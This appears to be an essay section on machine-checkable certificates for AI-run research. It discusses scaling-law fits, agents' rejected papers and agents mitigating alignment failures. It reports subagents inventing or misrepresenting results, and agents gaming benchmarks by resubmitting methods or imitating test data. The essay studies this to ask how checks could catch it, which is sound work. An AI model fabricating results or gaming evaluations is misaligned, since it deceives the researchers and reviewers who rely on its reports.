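*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that differences in the formula, the training setup, the evaluation and the fitting can all lead to significantly different conclusions. Papers can also define N, the model's size, differently. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended a different balance between model size and training data than later work did, left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of N. Two fits that define N differently can both be correct and still disagree, much as two formal statements can look the same but rely on different definitions.

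Chinchilla's practical advice held despite the errors. When Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the third method, its results agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice is robust to various changes in the analysis. A certificate for the fit would have caught a mistake, but agreement among three methods was better evidence for the conclusion than a correct fit by one alone.

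### Two papers by AI agents that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could answer the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns users when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

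They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their computing environment, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. Most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

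| Ground for rejection | Could a checker have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| A few failed attempts do not show that no detector can use the model's internal workings | Yes, if the agents had needed a proof for this claim, because they had none |
| The agents seem to have picked the personality traits by hand | No |
| One measure may be circular | Only after someone had defined what it should measure |
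| The detector paper adds little to earlier work | No, although a search program could find the earlier papers |
| The writing hides what the agents did and found | No |
| The main text exceeds the limit of nine pages | Yes |

In the detector paper, the agents' method beat two established methods on artificial data, scoring 0.76 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real data it scored only 0.60, and the agents did not compare it with the established methods there. A rerun could confirm both scores, but a reviewer had to notice the missing comparison and decide that it mattered.

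Certificates would have helped with some other problems. In five cases, agents working on part of a project misrepresented or invented results. The agent in charge caught all five, and a rerun could also have exposed them if the results came from code. Such certificates would have made the papers more trustworthy, but the reviewers would still have rejected them.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so this record doesn't show whether the program can recognize a good one, which a reviewer, like a checker, must do to be useful.

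Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Stronger models may do better, but someone would still have to judge whether their results answer the question.

### Ten measurable alignment failures

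AI agents did much better when people had defined success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, training small models for about 30 minutes at a time to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks.

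Their measure of success is how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of this figure over all the benchmarks for a failure. With three results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

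For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A checker could have supplied several of the grounds for accepting these results:

- Anyone with the weights can recompute a score when the scoring follows a fixed rule.
- A digital fingerprint can show that an agent didn't change the description of its method after seeing the result. The agents had to write this description before training.
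- Another fingerprint comparison can rule out exact copies of test questions in the training data.
- A short program can carry out the test for lost abilities, which disqualifies a method if its confidence interval on a general benchmark lies entirely below that of the original model.

The test for lost abilities also shows why people have to examine the rule a checker applies. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the original model gets 80% right. A trained model that gets 72% would pass, because the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly. The checker would apply the rule correctly and accept a model that had probably become worse.

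Other grounds depended on language models, which graded some of the answers and held longer conversations to look for bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 also inspected the agents' code for cheating, but the agents used the same model and could share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which a fingerprint would reveal. Others built training data that imitated the test, and a simple comparison would probably miss this.

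The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. These differences would make the comparison unfair even if both scores were certified.

Both studies relied mainly on agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in outcome probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and written the rules. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and most of the objections were about those decisions.

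### Whether research would drift towards what machines can check

If certificates make some results easier to publish, researchers may neglect questions whose answers can't be certified. This would be harmful in alignment, where much of the work is hard to supervise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that such work may contain errors that nobody notices. More certified results elsewhere could add to people's confidence without reducing these errors.

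There are already reasons for AI-run research to favour measurable questions. Chen and colleagues chose their topic partly because public benchmarks exist for it, and contrast it with harder problems such as finding out what a model really knows. Their agents cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150. A company that can automate only the measurable work at this price will probably do much more of it. Optimizing a measure can also defeat its purpose. When the agents optimized one benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not generalize.

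*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that research proposals by language models generally concentrate on new methods more than human papers do, and rarely offer theory or position papers. One model proposed a method at least 99% of the time in every area. This shows that AI can narrow the range of research, but not that certificates are the cause, since theory has the strongest certificates and language models seldom propose it.

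The history of conference papers gives the worry little support. The share of theory papers fell over the past decade, although for most of that time formal proofs took too much work to attract many authors. Conferences introduced checklists to encourage authors to document their experiments. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven practices at five conferences before and after the checklists. Progress was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, which is consistent with chance. Authors may respond more strongly to a certificate that improves their chances of acceptance, so this is only weak evidence that requirements leave research unchanged.

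Supporters of certificates reply that machines can take over routine checks and leave reviewers more time for judgment. This assumes that reviewers now do those checks. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, correctness is the primary criterion for theory papers, but reviewers aren't expected to verify every line. A formal proof would therefore often add a check that nobody makes today, which is valuable but saves little time. It also wouldn't settle disagreements about whether a result matters. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

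Where certificates do save reviewers time, more submissions could use it up. Suppose a reviewer has six hours per paper and spends two on routine checks and four on judgment. Certificates remove the routine checks, but the number of papers grows by half with no added reviewers. The reviewer now has four hours per paper, the same time for judgment as before. Growth of this size is plausible because AI systems can write papers cheaply.

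If conferences simply reward certificates, the worry about drift is therefore more convincing than the reply. Conferences could instead require certificates for routine claims, give no extra credit for them, and exempt claims that can't have one. Authors would then gain nothing by choosing an easily certified question. Conferences would also have to limit submissions or recruit more reviewers so that the time certificates save goes into judgment.
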